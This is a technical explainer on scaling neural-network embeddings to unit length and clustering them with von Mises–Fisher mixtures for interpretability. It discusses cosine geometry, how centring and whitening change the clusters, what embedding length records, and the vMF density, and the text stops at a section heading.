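# Unit-length embeddings and von Mises–Fisher mixtures for interpreting neural networks

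## Embeddings, directions and clusters

A neural network turns each input into lists of numbers that contain much of what the network has learned about the input. One family of interpretation methods scales these lists to length one, so that only their directions remain, and sorts the directions into groups with a statistical model called a von Mises–Fisher (vMF) mixture. The vMF distribution is the usual bell-shaped distribution on a sphere, with a single peak that falls off evenly on all sides. An analyst then examines the inputs in each group and names the group, for example "fruit" or "street scenes". The technique began in document clustering, and researchers now apply it to models of images, text and satellite data.

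People want a name for each cluster, but several earlier decisions can each change which inputs are grouped together. The first is what counts as "near", which needs only school geometry to explain.

### Encoders, embeddings and named groups

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input into a vector, an ordered list of d numbers. The vector is the input's embedding, and d is its dimension. BERT, a language model, produces 768 numbers for each word in a sentence. AlphaEarth, a model of satellite imagery, produces 64 numbers a year for every ten-metre square of land. A vector read from inside a larger model is usually called an activation, and the clustering methods handle it the same way.

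A single coordinate of an embedding need not mean anything. What carries meaning is mostly where embeddings lie relative to one another. Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, averaged the AlphaEarth embeddings of cultivated and of uncultivated land in Maine, then gave each new pixel the label of the nearer average. This crude rule reached 90.2% accuracy, against about 93.7% for a trained classifier. (Calling everything uncultivated would have scored about 82% on the same test area, so the gain is real but smaller than the headline figure suggests.)

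Mughees and colleagues started with labels, but an interpreter often has none and can use clustering to find out what distinctions a model makes. Language models give the same word a different vector in each context. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual reasoning that vectors with similar meaning or function form a "latent concept". *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) gives the example of the word "trump", whose occurrences fall into several clusters that capture different facets of the word. Clustering also lets a person look through a few hundred groups instead of half a million vectors. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found 1,000 clusters of activations in BERT and supplied 183 labelled ones.

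The clustering algorithm returns only a list of members for each group, so any name given to a group is a further hypothesis that may be wrong. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) clustered the representations of seven language models and matched the clusters against a large set of human-defined concepts. Clusters in the lower layers mostly reflected the form of words, such as shared affixes, while those in the middle and higher layers matched grammatical relations better. Some clusters had several facets, and no concept in the set explained them adequately.

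### Length, angle and the unit hypersphere

The length of a vector x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The dot product x·y of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The dot product of two unit-length vectors x and y is their cosine similarity. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The ordinary (Euclidean) distance between them is the length of their difference, ‖x − y‖.

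The two measures can group vectors differently, as with the points A = (1, 0), B = (10, 0) and C = (1, 1) in the plane.

| Pair | Distance | Cosine similarity | Distance after scaling to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| B and C | 9.06 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The choice between distance and angle changes how these points cluster, even before a model is fitted. Sorting them into two groups by distance puts A with C and leaves B alone, while sorting by angle puts A with B, because both lie on the same ray from the origin, and leaves C alone.

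Dividing every coordinate of a vector x by its length ‖x‖ scales the vector to length one. The results lie on the unit hypersphere, the set of all vectors of length one in d dimensions, which is a circle when d is 2 and the surface of a ball when d is 3. In the example, A and B both become (1, 0), so they are identical in every later step.

On the hypersphere the disagreement between distance and angle disappears. Expanding the squared distance gives

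‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y

and when both lengths are one, the dot product is the cosine, so that

‖x − y‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 cos(x, y) = 2 − 2 cos(x, y).

Between unit vectors, a larger cosine always means a smaller Euclidean distance. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that a nearest-neighbour search among them therefore returns the same list under either measure. Scaling the vectors to unit length is the choice that matters, and switching to Euclidean distance afterwards does not undo it.

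Bouhsine calls every metric "a geometric hypothesis", which seems right. Using Euclidean distance on unscaled vectors assumes that differences in length are meaningful, whereas using cosine similarity assumes they are not. Published methods use both. The study with the "trump" example clusters by squared Euclidean distance. Yu, Garg and colleagues include a comparison method that runs k-means, which normally uses Euclidean distance, on unscaled vectors, then assigns new vectors to the resulting centres by cosine similarity. With centres at B and C, this method would assign a new vector at A to B, although k-means would assign it to C.

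### What a mixture model assumes

A vMF mixture describes points that come from several overlapping sources, called components, each of which scatters points around its own preferred direction. *Clustering on the Unit Hypersphere using von Mises-Fisher Distributions* (Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues, 2005) defines the mixture by how it generates points. Each point is produced by picking a component at random, with some more likely than others, and then drawing from that component's vMF distribution. An analyst sees the points but not which component produced each one, and fits the mixture by finding the components that would best account for the points.

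Cropland may need more than one component. Mughees and colleagues note that "cultivated" land in Maine includes potatoes, hay and blueberries, and that each crop may point in its own direction. A single vMF distribution would cover them all with one round cluster. A mixture could give each crop its own component if the crops separate in the embedding.

Because the scatters overlap, it is often uncertain which component produced a point. The fitted mixture therefore gives each component a responsibility, which is the probability that it produced the point. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fits a vMF mixture to embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared space. For a picture of a fruit bowl, the paper reports 64.7% for a component with the keywords "apples, fruit, food", 24.4% for "bowl, orange, oranges" and 9.5%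 for "bananas, banana, table". The mixture assumes that exactly one component produced the embedding, so 64.7% is the probability that the apple component produced it, not a measure of how much of the picture is apple. The paper treats the image as a weighted combination of these concepts, which is an easy misreading because the bowl may well hold several fruits.

vMF components suit unit-length embeddings better than the more familiar Gaussian ones because a Gaussian spreads its probability through the whole space, including regions off the sphere where no unit vector can fall. *SiamMM* (2025) gives the same reason for preferring vMF mixtures. Mughees and colleagues caution that unit length makes a directional model appropriate, but only a test on the data can show that a particular one fits.

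### From documents to networks

The practice comes from information retrieval, where systems turn a document into a vector of word counts, with one coordinate per word in the vocabulary. A long report and a short note on the same subject use similar words in similar proportions, so their vectors point in similar directions but differ greatly in length. Scaling the vectors to length one removes this difference. Dhillon and Modha (2001) clustered such scaled vectors with spherical k-means, and the patent *Concept decomposition using clustering* describes the procedure. It starts with an arbitrary division of the documents into groups, then averages the vectors in each group and scales each average to length one. Every document then moves to the group whose average has the highest cosine similarity with it, and the process repeats until the grouping barely improves. Dhillon and Modha called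 the scaled averages "concept vectors", meaning only the typical direction of a group of documents. The patent's purpose was compression, since 1,000 concept vectors could stand in for a vocabulary of 100,000 words.

Banerjee and colleagues supplied the probability model four years later. They showed that spherical k-means is a special case of fitting a vMF mixture, and that letting each cluster have its own tightness gave better results on text and gene-expression data, especially where clusters overlapped or differed in size. Their work also gave theoretical support to the belief, previously based on experience, that direction matters much more than magnitude in text vectors. Elsewhere, Banerjee, Dhillon and colleagues call this belief "long-standing folklore".

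The common assumption that a vector's meaning lies in its direction is easy to justify for word counts, because the vector's length largely reflects the length of the document. That justification isn't guaranteed to hold for embeddings. *FlashHead* (2026) uses spherical k-means to sort the embeddings of the language model Llama-3.2's 128,256 vocabulary entries into 8,016 clusters, relying on earlier empirical findings that the meaning of such embeddings lies largely in their direction. Its purpose is to make the model run faster, and a poor cluster somewhat reduces speed or accuracy. The assumption deserves more scrutiny in interpretability, where grouping vectors badly leads to a false account of the model.

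### Two ways onto the sphere

Embeddings can reach the hypersphere by two routes, and a cluster means something different on each.

In case (a), the analyst scales a finished model's embeddings to length one and clusters them, without changing the model. Yu, Liu and colleagues do this with CLIP. They first whiten its embeddings, which means subtracting the average and rescaling the axes so that the data vary equally in every direction. Then they scale the results to length one, fit a mixture (of 500 components in their interpretation experiment) and describe each component by its top ten keywords. The analyst decides what to ignore, and any structure the clusters pick up was already in the embeddings, though whitening and scaling may have made it more or less prominent.

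In case (b), the analyst trains a new encoder that divides every output by its length (a unit-norm constraint), then clusters the outputs. The encoder can be small and can sit on top of an existing model.

In case (a), it matters a great deal how the model was trained. CLIP's training already compared embeddings by cosine similarity, so scaling them to unit length discards only their original lengths, which that comparison ignored. There is no such guarantee for other models. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that cosine similarities can be arbitrary for some linear models of the kind used in recommender systems. Such a model predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Suppose two items are at (1, 1) and (1, −1), at right angles to each other. Tripling the first coordinate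 of every item and dividing the first coordinate of every user by three leaves all the predictions unchanged, but it moves the two items to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8. If the training objective depends only on the predictions, it does not favour either version, so the angle between the items can vary from one training run to another, and scaling the vectors afterwards does not change that angle.

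Bouhsine applies the unit-length constraint during training, as in case (b), so that stretching an item vector would violate it. This removes most of the freedom to rescale, although Bouhsine claims to prove that it removes all of it. For example, if the original pair of items is scaled to length one, multiplying the first axis by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 keeps both items at length one but reduces the angle between them from 90 to 60 degrees. This depends on a special arrangement of the items, and a large set pointing in varied directions would normally rule it out.

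Training on the sphere can also create clusters that were not clear in the original embeddings, which is a drawback for an interpreter. In *Topic Discovery via Latent Space Clustering of Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) wanted to find the topics in a collection of texts. Grouping BERT's word embeddings directly, with a typical setting of 100 clusters, gave poor and unstable results, and a plot of 3,000 embeddings showed no clearly separate groups. They attribute this to BERT's training task, predicting hidden words, which by their analysis favours about 30,000 tiny clusters, one per vocabulary entry. So they kept BERT fixed and trained a new encoder to map its embeddings onto a sphere of lower dimension. One part of the training objective rewards well-separated clusters, whose number the user sets beforehand. Another part keeps the new embeddings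 close in meaning to the old ones, and the lower dimension encourages the encoder to drop details such as the difference between "play" and "plays".

The resulting topics were more coherent than those of the older topic models tested, so the method succeeds as a way to sort newspaper articles. Using the topics to infer how BERT itself organises words requires more care, because the training objective encouraged a separation between topics that BERT's own embeddings had not shown.

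## What scaling to unit length removes, and why the centre matters

The usual case for scaling embeddings to length one has three premises:

1. The meaning of an embedding lies in its direction.
2. Its length is a nuisance, as the length of a document is to someone who only wants to know its subject.
3. The origin, where every coordinate is zero, is the right point from which to measure angles.

If all three hold, scaling loses nothing of interest, and the angle between two embeddings measures how much their meanings differ. The argument also needs the rarely stated assumption that a step along one axis matters as much as an equal step along any other. The cosine sums the coordinate products with equal weight, so an axis with large values dominates it.

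Word counts meet these conditions fairly well. For example, their origin represents a document with no words. The origin of a network's embedding space has no such meaning unless training happens to give it one, so an analyst has to check the conditions for each model.

### Direction

The premise about direction is safest for models whose training never uses length. CLIP, for example, is trained to give each image a higher cosine similarity with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. Cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, so whatever CLIP uses to match captions to images must be in the directions.

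There is even a formal link to the vMF distribution. Hong (2026), in *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning*, considers a network that predicts the embedding of the next patch of an image. Training it to maximise the cosine between prediction and target is the same as fitting a vMF distribution of fixed tightness to the target's direction. But a loss that depends only on direction does not guarantee that the directions mean anything, because a network can reach the best possible cosine by giving every patch the same embedding. When Hong removed a safeguard against this in a small experiment on handwritten digits, the loss reached its optimum. The accuracy of a simple classifier reading the digit from the network's activations fell from 87.3% to 60.0%. (In the same test on small photographs, the accuracy did not fall.)

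Language models are a harder case. Most of them keep a running vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it. A layer first normalises its input to a roughly standard length, so its own computation hardly depends on the original length, but it adds its output to the original vector, not the normalised one. If the activation has length L and the addition has length a and is at right angles to it, the activation turns by arctan(a/L). An addition of length 1 turns an activation of length 1 by 45 degrees and an activation of length 10 by less than 6. Two activations that clustering by direction treats as identical at one layer can therefore point in different directions at the next, even if both receive the same addition.

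Still, directions seem to carry a lot of information in these models. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, compared four measures of how far a model uses the same representations for different languages, across 21 models from five families. One measure finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and counts how many languages they come from. It ignores length, yet it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well models fine-tuned on English tasks performed in other languages. This is good evidence that direction is informative, but it doesn't rule out that length would have helped too.

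### What the length records

Since a cosine loss ignores length, one might expect the lengths it leaves behind to be arbitrary. They turn out to be quite informative.

Scott, Gallagher and Mozer (2021), in *von Mises–Fisher Loss*, trained image classifiers with several losses and tested whether embedding length could separate correct outputs from wrong ones. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct output has a longer embedding than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

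| Training loss | MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product (the standard loss) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Cosine | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| ArcFace (cosine with a margin) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| vMF loss | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The cosine row is surprising because embedding length predicts errors at least as well as it does in the standard classifier, even though length has no effect on the cosine classifier's output. In the standard classifier, a link between length and accuracy is natural because a longer embedding makes the output more confident.

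Scott and colleagues suggest that an ambiguous picture gets pulled towards several classes at once, and that these pulls roughly cancel, leaving its embedding near the origin. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) gives a more exact account. A training step on a cosine loss pushes an embedding at right angles to its current direction, because changing only its length would not change the cosine. By Pythagoras' theorem, such a push always makes the vector longer, so a vector of length 3 that moves 4 at right angles ends up with length 5. Embeddings of familiar inputs receive more pushes in a consistent direction, so they grow more. On this account, the ambiguous picture has a short embedding because it failed to grow, rather than because it was pulled towards the origin. The proof assumes that each embedding can move independently,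 but in a real network all embeddings depend on the same weights, and Draganov and colleagues saw lengths shrink during some training runs.

They tested the idea on SimCLR and SimSiam, two methods that train an encoder without labels by making the embeddings of altered copies of an image point the same way. After 512 passes through CIFAR-10, the training images had the longest embeddings on average. Unseen images from the same ten classes had slightly shorter ones, and images from CIFAR-100 had much shorter ones. The pattern also held when the two datasets were swapped. The researchers then sorted embeddings into twenty bins by length and classified each image by its nearest neighbours in cosine similarity. Accuracy rose steadily with length. Among images that had each been labelled by about 50 volunteers, the volunteers disagreed less about those with longer embeddings.

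Length also affects how fast an encoder learns. Suppose two embeddings that should match both have length ρ and stand at an angle φ. Draganov and colleagues prove that one step of training with learning rate γ raises their cosine similarity by less than

2γ sin²φ / ρ²

so doubling the length cuts this limit to a quarter. To keep the embeddings short, they divided all of the network's starting weights by a constant. For SimSiam on a 100-class set of photographs, dividing by 8 raised nearest-neighbour accuracy after 100 passes from 40.5% to 50.2%. After 500 passes, dividing by 9 still gave 67.2% against 62.0%. The gain was larger when some classes were much rarer than others (61.7% against 47.0% on an unbalanced CIFAR-10). This matters for encoders trained under a unit-norm constraint, case (b). The constraint removes length from the output, but the length before the final division still influences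 which directions the encoder has learned by the time training stops.

A longer CLIP embedding does not always mean a more confident model. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that in MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the longest embeddings belonged to odd captions such as "I am not sure what this image is". They also define the conformity of an embedding as its average cosine similarity to the others in a collection, which is high for commonplace scenes. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, measured a correlation of 0.86 between conformity and length in a larger CLIP model, so typical inputs tended to have longer embeddings in that model. Anyone who uses length as a sign of confidence has to test it on the model and type of input in question.

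For many image encoders, scaling barely rearranges the points because the embeddings already have nearly equal lengths. Ahnouch and Elaachak measured six encoders and found that the standard deviation of the raw length was only 2% to 7% of the average (4.4% for the larger CLIP model). In a model whose embedding lengths vary widely, scaling magnifies the noise in short embeddings. An error of 0.1 perpendicular to the vector turns a vector of length 10 by about half a degree and a vector of length 0.1 by 45 degrees, but both vectors count equally after scaling.

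An analyst can still scale embeddings to unit length, but should keep the original lengths and check them for each cluster, because a cluster of mostly short embeddings may represent inputs that the model handles badly rather than a concept. In case (b), the length to keep is the one just before the encoder's final division. Scott and colleagues go further with a vMF loss that treats each embedding as a vMF distribution whose tightness is the embedding's length. This reduced the mismatch between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy by 40% to 70% on three of the four datasets.

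### The centre

The angle between two vectors depends on the origin from which it is measured. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. Adding an offset of (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11). Their dot product is 220 and each has a squared length of 221, so their cosine similarity is now 220/221, or 0.995. The distance between the two points has not changed. The table also includes two pairs that start out pointing in opposite directions.

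| Pair | Cosine similarity | After adding (10, 10) to both |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.995 |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.995 |
| (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | −1 | 1 |

The offset squeezes all the cosines into a narrow range near 1. It also moves the last pair to (11, 11) and (9, 9), which lie on the same ray from the origin. Scaling to unit length then maps them to the same point and permanently removes the difference between them. The remedy is to centre the embeddings, by subtracting their average, before scaling them.

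Researchers call this crowding into a narrow range of directions anisotropy. A common offset is one cause of it, and a simple calculation connects the two. Write m for the average embedding and s for the typical distance of an embedding from that average. Two unrelated embeddings share only m, so their dot product is about ‖m‖², while each has a squared length of about ‖m‖² + s². With r = ‖m‖/s, their average cosine similarity is therefore roughly

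r² / (1 + r²).

In the example, r² is 200, which again gives 0.995. Levi and Gilboa measured r in CLIP and found 0.94 for images and 1.03 for captions, which implies average cosines of about 0.47 and 0.51 between unrelated inputs. The averages can be much higher in language models. At the layers Holmström and colleagues examined, random pairs of activations had average cosines between 0.86 and 0.99. If a common offset were the only cause, an average of 0.99 would mean the offset was about ten times as large as the spread.

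Levi and Gilboa found that CLIP's embeddings lie in two shells, one for images and one for captions, with almost none near the middle of either. Both shells are stretched in some directions, and neither is centred on the origin. A few coordinates account for most of the offset, and two were enough to separate every image from every caption in MS-COCO. If images and captions are pooled and scaled before fitting a mixture, the most prominent division is therefore likely to be between images and captions. Subtracting one overall average would leave that gap in place. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) follows the usual solution of subtracting an image average from images and a text average from text before scaling.

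That study computed its text average from the 13,000 most frequent words in MS-COCO captions, and its image averages from two datasets, one of them of satellite pictures. The choice of data affects the directions of the centred embeddings. For example, a two-dimensional embedding at (11, 10) points along the first axis if the average is (10, 10), but 45 degrees away from that axis if the average is (10, 9). After centring, an embedding's direction describes how an input differs from a particular reference collection, so a report on the clusters should name that collection.

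There is also a case against centring. Levi and Gilboa shifted CLIP's image embeddings by various fractions of their average, from subtracting all of it, which centres them on the origin, to adding all of it, which doubles their offset. CLIP's loss was lowest near the embeddings' original position. They argue that many captions in a large collection fit more than one image, so hedging on commonplace scenes reduces the loss. Hedging is possible because an embedding that points along the average direction has a fairly high cosine similarity with everything. A centred cloud has no such direction. In line with this, conformity and the cosine with the average embedding had a correlation of 0.9998, so in CLIP the average direction seems to reflect how ordinary an input is.

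This is a good reason not to dismiss the offset as an accident, but it doesn't settle whether an analyst should centre the embeddings. The loss measures how well images match captions, whereas a person clustering images wants to know how they differ from one another. Both choices are legitimate, but they lead to different claims about the model. Clusters of uncentred embeddings describe similarity as CLIP's training defined it, while clusters of centred embeddings describe departures from the average image.

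Centring may also matter less than a cosine of 0.99 suggests. When Holmström and colleagues subtracted the average activation and recomputed their nearest-neighbour measure, it changed by an average of only 0.003 across the 21 models. This is probably because a large offset pushes the cosines closer together but mostly keeps their order. Only differences along the offset are lost, and that is one direction among hundreds or thousands. Crowding doesn't necessarily make a model worse either, since the two model families that did best across languages were also the most anisotropic.

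### Whitening and the Mahalanobis cosine

Centring moves the cloud of embeddings without changing its shape. If the cloud is long and thin, a few directions still dominate the cosines. In Qwen3-8B, a language model, Holmström and colleagues found a layer at which two directions out of thousands accounted for 98% of the variance. If that variance comes from most tokens rather than a few extreme ones, centred and scaled activations from that layer lie close to a circle, and clustering them mainly divides the circle into arcs.

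Whitening deals with both the offset and the shape. When the axes are uncorrelated, it subtracts the average from each coordinate and divides by that coordinate's standard deviation. When they are correlated, it first finds the uncorrelated directions. In matrix form, an embedding z becomes

y = Σ^(−1/2) (z − μ)

where μ is here the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of variances and correlations between coordinates.

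Suppose a centred collection has a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and contains the points P = (10, 1) and Q = (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/101 = 0.98, because their first coordinates are much larger than their second. Whitening rescales them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Whether P and Q should count as close or unrelated depends on whether the second axis contains meaning or noise, which the geometry does not determine.

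The cosine between whitened embeddings also has an expression in terms of the original ones:

cos(yᵢ, yⱼ) = (zᵢ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (zⱼ − μ) / (‖zᵢ − μ‖_Σ ‖zⱼ − μ‖_Σ)

Here ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) is the Mahalanobis length of v. It measures v relative to the usual spread of the data in that direction, so a deviation of 5 counts for little where deviations of 10 are common. The cosine above is therefore called the Mahalanobis cosine. Several matrices whiten the same data, as *Training-free Detection of Generated Videos via Spatial-Temporal Likelihoods* (2026) notes, but they differ only by a rotation. Since rotations preserve angles, the choice of matrix cannot affect clusters on the sphere, but it does change the individual coordinates, which matters to anyone trying to interpret them.

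### Whether to whiten before scaling

Yu, Liu and colleagues whiten CLIP's image and caption embeddings separately before scaling them and fitting a vMF mixture. They argue that if an analyst scales the raw embeddings first, the mixture has to fit both the overall lopsidedness of the cloud and the real groups within it. Components then line up with the directions of greatest variance instead of with meanings, which produces redundant components and unstable estimates of how tight each one is. Whitening first removes the lopsidedness, so the mixture only has to fit the groups. They add that whitening does not assume that the data follow a Gaussian, since it only equalises variances.

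The reasoning is plausible, but it assumes that the directions of greatest variance are a nuisance produced by dataset bias and frequent concepts. The paper says that the problems occur "in practice", but its ablation study varies the number of components and keywords and does not compare results with and without whitening.

Ahnouch and Elaachak give reason to doubt that the large directions are a nuisance. They describe an embedding as a few leading directions that carry most of the meaning, plus a remainder that the encoder treats as noise. Whitening gives every direction the same variance, so it magnifies the noise the most. In their measurements, the leading directions accounted for 66% to 69% of the squared length before whitening and 9% to 27% after. The larger CLIP model had about 95 such directions out of 768.

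Their paper is about length, but the same shares also affect cosines. If two centred CLIP embeddings agree perfectly in the 95 leading directions and are unrelated in the other 673, their cosine similarity is about two thirds before whitening and about 95/768, or 0.12, afterwards. The match is much weaker but still detectable, because unrelated whitened vectors in 768 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero. Averaging over many members of a cluster helps, since unrelated noise cancels out, but the assignment of any single embedding remains less certain.

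Directions with little variance can still carry information, as they do in the multilingual models. One of the four measures that Holmström and colleagues tested keeps the directions that make up 98% of the variance, fits a Gaussian mixture with one component per language, and counts the tokens that are more likely under another language's component than under their own. A high count is supposed to show that languages share representations. In every model with a high score, two directions made up the 98%. At the layers with high scores, simple classifiers trained to identify a token's language did no better than chance using those two directions, but were 96% to 99% accurate using the discarded ones. The scores were high because the measure had discarded the information that separates the languages.

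The same measure also failed in the opposite way. XGLM, a multilingual model with variance spread over thousands of directions, scored 0.03. This was no higher than OPT's score, although OPT was trained almost entirely on English and XGLM did far better on tasks in other languages (0.55 against 0.41).

Variance is therefore a poor guide to meaning. Leaving the data unwhitened would have hidden language identity in these models, while whitening CLIP dilutes the directions that seem to matter most. An analyst can cluster the data with and without whitening and compare the results, ideally against a property with known labels. Clusters that appear only after whitening may still be real, but they depend on an assumption about the low-variance directions, which the analyst should check.

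In the larger CLIP model, whitening also increases the variation in length that the later scaling removes. The lengths of image embeddings vary by about 4% before whitening and about 14% after it, and those of caption embeddings vary by 19% after it. Raw length rose with conformity, whereas whitened length fell with it and had a correlation of 0.80 with a separate estimate of how atypical an input is. Whitened length also depends on direction. Images that lean towards the leading direction tend to have shorter whitened embeddings, with a correlation of −0.45, while artificial Gaussian data with the same average and covariance show almost no correlation. Scaling therefore shortens embeddings more in some regions of the cloud than in others.

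Ahnouch and Elaachak saw this last effect only when they estimated the whitening on one half of the data and applied it to the other. When they used the same 5,000 embeddings for both steps, the correlation almost disappeared, because whitening forces certain averages to match their target values on the data used to estimate it. Yu, Liu and colleagues also estimate their whitening on about 5,000 MS-COCO examples, which is not a large sample for 768 dimensions. Estimating the whitening on a separate sample is a simple precaution against this problem.

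### Axes without a fixed scale

The argument for whitening is stronger for models whose training leaves the scale of each axis undetermined. The standard example is the recommender systems that Steck and colleagues analysed. Stretching an axis for the items and shrinking it by the same factor for the users changes the cosines between items but none of the predictions.

Whether this freedom exists depends on the penalty that models of this kind usually include to keep the numbers from growing too large. If the penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, stretching an axis doesn't change it, and the cosines are arbitrary. If it applies to each matrix separately, stretching usually increases it, and training reaches a solution that is unique apart from rotations, so the cosines are unique as well. In linear models, the first penalty corresponds to randomly dropping parts of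 the input during training, and the second resembles weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

Steck and colleagues illustrated the difference with simulated data on 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known groups. Under the first penalty, three reasonable ways of scaling the axes gave very different similarities between items, although the model's predictions stayed the same.

Whitening removes this ambiguity. If every embedding z becomes Dz, where D is a diagonal matrix that stretches the axes, then the average becomes Dμ and the covariance becomes DΣD. The stretching cancels in the Mahalanobis cosine:

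(Dz − Dμ)ᵀ (DΣD)⁻¹ (Dz − Dμ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and the same happens for the product of two different embeddings. Two training runs that differ only in how they stretch the axes therefore give identical cosines after whitening. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (2026) uses whitening in this way to put CLIP models into a standard form. It needs no retraining, only one fixed linear map, and in that paper's version it leaves the model's dot-product scores unchanged. Whitening images and captions separately, as Yu, Liu and colleagues do, generally changes the scores between the two.

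However, reproducible cosines are not necessarily meaningful. Steck and colleagues consider the extreme case of a model with as many dimensions as items. One permitted scaling makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself, which they call "quite a bizarre result". Whitening has almost the same effect when there are no more points than dimensions, because it puts every pair at the same angle whatever the points represent. This effect fades as the number of points grows, which is another reason to estimate whitening on a sample much larger than the number of dimensions.

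The ambiguity also doesn't justify whitening every model. Bouhsine points out that CLIP and similar models scale their embeddings to unit length inside the training loss, so the freedom to stretch axes does not arise in the same way. Anisotropy is then the only argument for whitening CLIP embeddings. For a model trained on dot products, whitening can only make the cosines reproducible.

Steck and colleagues suggest other remedies: training on cosine similarity from the start, standardising the data before training, or mapping the embeddings back to the original data and comparing them there. Their proofs cover only linear models, but they expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, since different layers often combine several penalties, each of which can scale the axes differently. This expectation is reasonable but unproven. Work on identifiability studies how far training determines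 a deep network's representation.

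## The von Mises–Fisher distribution and what its concentration means

When every embedding has length one, a clustering model has to describe how directions scatter within each cluster. The vMF distribution does this with the mean direction μ, a unit vector at the cluster's centre, and the concentration κ, which sets how tightly the cluster gathers around μ. In high dimensions, a cluster with a large κ is often still widely spread. For example, a cluster with a κ of about 500 can consist almost entirely of embeddings that lie some 60 degrees from its centre.

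Mardia (2024), in *Fisher's Legacy of Directional Statistics, and Beyond to Statistics on Manifolds*, traces a general form of the von Mises–Fisher distribution to Langevin's work on magnetism in 1905. R. A. Fisher worked out the version for an ordinary sphere in the 1920s and published it in 1953, when geologists brought him measurements of the magnetism of Icelandic lava flows. He argued that astronomers' errors are small enough to treat the sphere as flat, but the lava directions scattered so widely that the sphere's curvature mattered. The directions in a cluster of embeddings usually scatter widely too.

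### The density

The density at a unit vector x is

f(x) = C_d(κ) exp(κ μ·x).

The density depends only on μ·x, the cosine of the angle between x and μ. It is highest at μ and lowest at the opposite point, −μ. The concentration κ sets how steeply it falls. With κ = 5, the density at μ is about 12 times (e^2.5) the density 60 degrees away and about 148 times (e^5) the density 90 degrees away.

The constant C_d(κ) makes the total probability equal one:

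C_d(κ) = κ^(d/2−1) / ((2π)^(d/2) I_(d/2−1)(κ))

Here I_(d/2−1) is a modified Bessel function of the first kind, which numerical libraries can compute. It comes from integrating exp(κ μ·x) over the unit hypersphere, and C_d(κ) is one divided by that integral. In three dimensions the constant simplifies to κ/(4π sinh κ). In hundreds of dimensions the Bessel function can become too large or too small for a computer to store, so programs work with its logarithm or avoid computing it.

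When κ = 0, the exponential equals one everywhere and the distribution is uniform. When κ is very large compared with d, the cluster covers such a small patch that the hypersphere is nearly flat across it, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian with variance 1/κ in each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to μ. In 768 dimensions, κ = 512 is too small for this approximation. The Gaussian would put the average squared distance from the axis through μ at 767/512, or about 1.5, but no point on the hypersphere is more than 1 from that axis.

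### Two derivations

The first derivation starts from an analyst who knows only the average vector of a distribution on the hypersphere. Many distributions have that average, and a cautious analyst might choose the one with the highest entropy, −∫ f log f, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The review *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* notes that the answer is a vMF distribution. To see why, let f be the vMF distribution with the required average and g any other distribution with the same average. The logarithm of f is log C_d(κ) + κ μ·x, and its expected value depends only on the average of x, so it is the same under g as under f. A general inequality (Gibbs' inequality) says that −∫ g log g is never larger than −∫ g log f. Together these give

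−∫ g log g ≤ −∫ g log f = −∫ f log f,

so g cannot have the higher entropy.

This makes the vMF distribution a sensible default when we know only the average of the embeddings. But an analyst with thousands of embeddings knows much more than that, so the argument doesn't justify ignoring an elongated cluster in the data.

The second derivation starts from a Gaussian in the full space, with centre m and the same variance σ² in every direction. Suppose someone keeps only the draws whose length is exactly one, which statisticians call conditioning on length one. The density of a draw is proportional to exp(−‖x − m‖²/(2σ²)), and when ‖x‖ = 1,

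‖x − m‖² = 1 + ‖m‖² − 2 m·x.

Only the last term varies with x, so the density on the hypersphere is proportional to exp(m·x/σ²). This is a vMF distribution whose mean direction is m/‖m‖ and whose concentration is

κ = ‖m‖/σ².

### Dividing by length is not conditioning

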